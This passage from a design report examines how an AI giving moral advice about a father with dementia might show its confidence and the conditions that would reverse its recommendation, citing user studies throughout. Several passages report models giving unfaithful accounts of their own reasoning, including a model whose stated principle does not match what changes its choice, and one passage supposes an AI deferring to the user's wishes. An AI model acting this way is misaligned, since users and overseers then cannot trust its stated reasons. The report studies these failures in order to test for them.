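Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were more accurate in these cases, but their own answers to the questions were no better. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI, and chose its answer 82% of the time. The daughter, by contrast, can draw on 40 years of knowing her father if she learns that the AI is unsure how he would take to a home.

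Newer studies suggest that labels have fairly small effects. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels, percentages and several ways of showing sources. These slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Nobody will ever tell the daughter whether she was right about the promise, so such feedback would not correct a misleading label on moral advice.

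The AI's certainty can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a 1-to-7 scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Where the label is placed may also matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on small pieces of the text made people agree with the AI more, while marking it on the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. This is a reason to try one label for the whole recommendation before highlighting individual words.

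### Words or numbers

Most readers find words more natural than numbers, but numbers are less ambiguous, according to research cited in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). Still, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that people interpret similarly enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". All five describe probability, so the AI could use them for the risk that the father will wander again, but they are less suited to describing how much the promise should count.

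Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of first-person wording. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with users. In a moral recommendation, "60%" could mean any of the four things described above, and it would look more exact than any of the evidence behind it. Plain phrases such as "a close call" and "fairly clear to me" seem safer.

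### Evidence from moral dilemmas

Experiments that vary how confident an AI sounds about moral advice seem to be rare. One of the closest is *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024), in which people discussed moral dilemmas with an AI, made decisions and rated how certain they were. The researchers varied the AI's nonverbal emotional cues and kept emotion out of its words, so the study can't show how a phrase like "fairly confident" would affect people. They do point out that uncertainty can be useful, because people who feel less sure than they would like tend to think harder.

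AI advice may remove that benefit even without a label. In two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer about 36% and 44% of the time. When people could ask an AI, they almost never declined, and in another study AI advice almost doubled their confidence. The questions had right answers, so we can't assume the same would happen with a promise to a parent. But if it did, a daughter with good reason to stay undecided for another week might decide that evening, and a firm label would make that more likely.

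### Labels that never vary and labels that persuade

A confidence label is useless if the AI attaches the same one to every answer. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test, although all four models tested got fewer than half of those questions right. Ending every moral answer with "I am fairly confident, but not certain" would sound humbler but be just as uninformative.

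A designer can test whether the confidence labels are informative by running the AI on 100 dilemmas, some nearly one-sided and some very hard, and counting how often each label appears. She can then check whether the firmer labels mostly go to recommendations that stayed the same when the dilemma was reworded. If nearly every answer gets the same label, or firm labels are just as common on recommendations that changed, she should remove the label and keep the flag.

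Expressing high confidence can also make a recommendation more persuasive than it deserves to be. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording may amplify a confident message just as it amplifies a doubtful one. They cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that the most persuasive hedges were personal ones and ones that suggest something is likely, such as "probably". "I would probably start looking for a care home" combines both kinds, so a designer who adds such a sentence out of caution could make the advice more persuasive.

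One response is to let the AI use labels only to express doubt, never to add emphasis. Readers may then take an unlabelled answer to be certain. Kim and colleagues' figures show no clear sign of this. The two groups that saw some uncertainty agreed with about 80% and 85% of the unmarked answers, compared with 81% in the group that saw none.

The rule would need an exception for clear cases. If the daughter asked whether she could lock her father in alone for the weekend, "I lean slightly against it" would badly mislead her.

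## Saying what would change the recommendation

A confidence label shows the daughter how firmly the AI recommends a care home, but not what she would have to discover or believe to justify rejecting that advice. Reversal conditions give her this information. If the AI adds that it would recommend something else "if a night carer could keep him safe at home", she can call a night carer to find out whether that is possible.

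### Facts, priorities and principles

Some conditions that would reverse the recommendation are facts about the case. The daughter can ask an agency whether a carer could sit with her father every night, and what it would cost. She can't yet check whether he would settle in a home, though a trial stay would give her some idea. A factual condition should be specific, because "if he could be safe at home" leaves her to work out what would make him safe, which is much of what she wanted help with.

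Other conditions depend on which values she puts first, such as "if the promise matters more to you than his safety". No agency can settle that for her, and the AI shouldn't guess it from the way she writes. She has to decide, and she may not know her answer until she has thought about it.

A condition can also be a disputed principle, such as "if a promise still binds you once the other person can no longer release you from it". This is a claim about promises in general, so it would apply to her brother's promises as much as to hers. She can't look it up, but she can hear arguments for and against it, and she might decide that she had been mistaken. (Someone who thinks moral questions have no correct answers will see little difference between a principle and a priority.)

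The opening sample's condition about keeping a promise "whatever the consequences" is a priority, and also a principle if she thinks everyone should do the same.

The AI can word each condition to show her what kind of work it requires. For "if you can find", she needs to make some phone calls. For "if it matters more to you", she needs to consider what she cares about, and for "if you think that", she needs to take a view on a question people disagree about. A condition like "if a home would be cruel to him" combines several kinds of work, and the AI should split it up.

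### Working out a value condition

Suppose the AI scores two options from 0 to 10 on keeping the promise and on safety. The care home gets some points for keeping the promise because she would visit every day.

| Option | Promise | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 3 |
| Care home | 4 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight she puts on the promise, from 0 to 1, with the remainder on safety:

> staying = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
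>
> moving = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Staying wins when 3 + 5*w* is greater than 9 − 5*w*, which means when *w* is above 0.6.

Few people could say whether their weight for the promise is above 0.6, so the AI has to put the threshold into words. At the threshold, the promise counts one and a half times as much as safety (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so "if keeping your promise matters clearly more to you than his safety" is more accurate than "if the promise matters more to you than his safety". The second wording would wrongly include a daughter with a weight of 0.55, whose scores favour moving (6.25) over staying (5.75).

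A new fact can change the threshold. Suppose she finds a night carer, and staying at home with the carer scores 7 on both counts. Its total is then 7 whatever *w* is. A care home now wins only if *w* is below 0.4, so she would have to care clearly more about safety than about the promise. The AI should therefore mention the carer before it mentions her priorities.

### What the scores leave out

The 0.6 threshold is less exact than it looks, partly because it depends on how the AI set up the scales. If the AI had scored the promise out of 5 instead of 10, giving 4 and 2, the threshold would be 0.75. A daughter who gave the promise a weight of 0.7 would then keep her father at home on one scale and move him on the other, even though neither the case nor her values had changed.

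Adding up scores also treats the promise and his safety as separate, so the AI takes a side on a disputed principle when it fills in the table. One view in the survey is that she made the promise to protect him. On that view, leaving him in danger hardly counts as keeping it, so staying at home shouldn't score 8.

A weight also misrepresents someone who thinks she must keep her promise whatever happens. A weight of 1 gives the answer she wants, but it implies that his safety doesn't matter to her. If she had to choose between two homes, and either choice would break the promise, she would surely take the safer one.

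Weighing exercises can still be useful. *Clarifying Values*, a review of trials of decision aids for patients, found that exercises that asked people to clarify their values reduced the share of choices that conflicted with those values by about 4 percentage points. Methods that scored options against several criteria did best. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a weighing exercise brought choices closer to patients' values, although patients did not feel clearer about their values or less torn. Researchers need a record of a patient's values to judge whether a choice matches them, and if that record is a set of scores, methods that also produce scores may have an advantage.

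The designer can use the calculations to check that the sentence should say "clearly more" rather than "more", but it is best to show the daughter only the sentence.

### Why an AI may be wrong about what would change its mind

The easiest way to get conditions that would reverse a recommendation is to ask the AI for them. It will nearly always supply some, but it can write a plausible condition without working out what it would recommend if that condition held. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a simple check for this. For example, after a model rewrites a CV to reverse its own hiring recommendation, it is given the new CV to see whether its recommendation changes.

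Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether models could find the smallest change to an input that would change their prediction. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. The income task had only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could ask each model about all of them and map where its prediction changed. They did the same for two other tasks, on house prices and heart disease.

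For every combination, they asked the model to alter the case so that it would have made the opposite prediction. They then gave it the altered case in a new conversation, where its first answer couldn't influence it. These are averages across the models:

| What they asked for | Prediction changed (income task) | Smallest possible change found (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any alteration that would work | 97% | 3% |
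| The smallest alteration that would work | 36% | 15% |

When they weren't asked to keep changes small, the models usually changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. The equivalent for the daughter would be "I would recommend keeping him at home if he didn't have dementia", which is true but doesn't help her. When the models tried to make small changes, most of those changes didn't produce the intended result. "I would recommend keeping him at home if he had gone out at night only once" sounds more informative, but the AI might still recommend a care home in that case.

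Random variation doesn't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed alterations failed under every wording. They also read 30 samples of another model's step-by-step reasoning and found that it never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. They point out that standard training doesn't reward models for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation.

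The seven models are now old, and those tasks were not moral ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did better among ten open models that altered film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in size, the alterations changed the model's answer about 12 percentage points more often. But when the models first identified their key evidence, the alterations matched human reasoning better and changed the answer less often. A designer could easily make a similar change and accidentally make the stated conditions more convincing but less accurate.

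Models' explanations may be especially poor guides to what would change their answers to moral questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a similar case. Across 18 newer models, explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. For dilemmas about whether a car should swerve, the average was 6%, the lowest of the seven subjects tested.

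In one of these dilemmas, four men would die if the car went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who took the stated principle seriously might have focused on the difference between acting and standing by, even though the recommendation changed with who would die.

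### The rerun check

The designer can test a condition before the daughter sees it by altering the case as the condition describes and giving it to the AI in a new conversation. The designer keeps the condition only if the recommendation changes. Conditions to test can come from the AI or from the narrower versions of the case in a reliance certificate.

The tester should run each version more than once. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models assign blame in 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, but the models' verdicts also changed 4% to 13% of the time when the dilemma and the request stayed the same. Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view altered 24%. The format of the request, including whether the model had to give its explanation before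 or after its verdict, had an even larger effect. The tester should therefore add the condition in one plain sentence, in the daughter's own voice, and change nothing else, including the instructions to the AI.

She also needs a control, an added sentence that shouldn't matter. A model can write such sentences. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to add irrelevant details to moral dilemmas, and two experts who checked 30 of the results agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

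With 20 runs of each version, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Change to the case | Care home | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 |
| "His street is lined with lime trees." | 19 | 1 |
| "I would like to keep him at home." | 18 | 2 |
| He has gone out at night once, not twice | 17 | 3 |
| "A carer can sit with him every night." | 1 | 19 |
| "The promise matters more to me than his safety." | 11 | 9 |
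| "The promise matters clearly more to me than his safety." | 2 | 18 |

If the designer requires at least 18 matching answers, as before, the night carer qualifies as a condition but the single night-time outing doesn't. The last two rows again show the difference between "more" and "clearly more", here in the AI's behaviour. The sentence about wanting to keep him at home is a second control. If that sentence alone had reversed the recommendation, the AI would probably have been deferring to her wishes, and we could conclude little from its response to her priorities.

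A condition can pass this test and still be a bigger change than necessary, as the models' alterations were in the 2025 study. If having a carer every night changes the recommendation, the designer should try five nights a week, then three, and report the smallest number that still changes it.

Seven versions at 20 runs each make 140 answers, which may be too many for a live conversation. Fewer answers are needed if the assistant runs each altered case five times and keeps the condition only if all five recommendations change. A condition that changes the recommendation in half of runs would pass about 3% of such tests (0.5⁵), and one that changes it in 90% of runs would pass 59%. The daughter would therefore miss some reliable conditions but rarely see an unreliable one.

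Principles need a different test. If the tester adds "Suppose a promise still binds when nobody can release you from it" and the AI changes its recommendation, that may show only that the AI can reason from a supposition. Changing a detail that should not matter under the AI's stated principle reveals more, as when the researchers swapped the men and women. If the AI says that the promise no longer binds because it was always about the father's welfare, it should give the same advice when the parent is a mother or the person asking is a son.

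Suppose an AI recommends keeping a mother at home but not a father in the same situation. It could accurately tell the father's child, "I would recommend something else if he were your mother." But it should withhold the recommendation, because rerunning the case with a condition changed can show that the condition affects the AI's answer without showing that it should.

### Starting from what the user already values

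In a value condition, the AI normally tells the daughter what it would recommend if she cared about different things. The AI could also show her how something she already cares about might support the other option. If she puts her father's safety first, the AI might say, "I would keep him at home if he panics in strange places, because he might be safer in rooms he knows."

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues provide some evidence that people like this sort of advice. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For each dilemma, they chose which adviser they would want to ask. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the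 party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because it would be good for her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

| Recommended the option that the person's values favoured | Reasoned from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

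The most popular adviser shared people's values but recommended the opposite option. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it rests on something they care about. That would favour conditions like the one about panic over conditions that ask the daughter to imagine being someone else.

But two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so people who preferred it could choose between two advisers, while people who preferred the other option had only one. Those two recommended the option favoured by people's values and together received 60% of the choices. The researchers inferred which option each person's values favoured from the questionnaire and didn't ask people what they would do themselves, so the third adviser's 40% could have come largely from people who simply agreed with its recommendation. Of the two advisers that agreed, people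 chose the one that reasoned from their own values about as often as the other.

Park and colleagues also didn't test the effect of saying what would change a recommendation. Each adviser argued confidently for one option, and the study measured which adviser people chose, so the results don't show whether anyone thought harder or changed a decision.

### A way to disagree, or an air of rigour

The best argument for reversal conditions is that they give the daughter a practical way to disagree. If the AI writes only "I would start looking for a care home, because I put his safety first", she can reject the advice but may feel she is overruling an adviser that knows more about dementia than she does. If it adds the condition about the carer and she finds such a carer, she can keep her father at home without having to win an argument. Applying the conditions also requires knowledge that only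 she has or can get. This mainly serves one of the senses of autonomy separated earlier, acting on reasons one has weighed.

The conditions can also narrow her thinking. If her real objection is that her father would hate to eat with strangers, and the AI's conditions mention only a carer and the promise, she may conclude that her objection doesn't count. Writing "for example" before the conditions would help a little. The wording can shame her, too. The condition "if you would rather keep your word than keep him alive" might pass the rerun check, but few daughters would admit that it described them.

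Saying what would change the recommendation also makes the answer longer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to have more confidence in an AI's answer when its explanation is longer, and precise conditions may make a recommendation look tested even if it hasn't been. Krügel and colleagues found that advice with no argument moved people at least as much as advice with one, so adding text around a recommendation won't reliably weaken its influence.

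Studies of related kinds of explanation have had mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants who saw the range of values that would have changed an AI's output relied on the AI more than people who saw no explanation, although the effect disappeared when key information about the case was hidden. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect on reliance. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that a model's explanations helped people predict its answers to altered cases, and also made people more confident.

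By contrast, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied on an AI's writing suggestions about 20% less on average after seeing its values. The reduction was largest when the researchers showed the AI's values without comparing them with the user's own. A value condition also shows what the AI puts first, so it might make the daughter more cautious in the same way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people over-relied on an AI less when they saw reasons for other answers than when they saw only reasons for the AI's answer.

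None of these experiments attached reversal conditions to a moral recommendation, and there seems to be no published experiment on whether such conditions reduce anchoring. A designer who expects them to do so is therefore guessing, and the case for including them rests on the argument about disagreement.

She could find out by running the opposite-recommendation test in two versions, one with the conditions and one with neutral text of the same length in their place. As in the earlier worked test, detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps would take nearly 800 people in each group.

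A smaller gap might mean that people were using the conditions, or only that the conditions made them wary of the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports that three ways of discouraging reliance on a language model's advice tended to reduce both useful and harmful reliance. To tell which explanation is right, the designer can have everyone read the recommendation of a care home, but tell half of them that a night carer is available. If people are using the condition about the carer, that condition should make them less likely to choose the care home when there is a carer and have little effect when there isn't.
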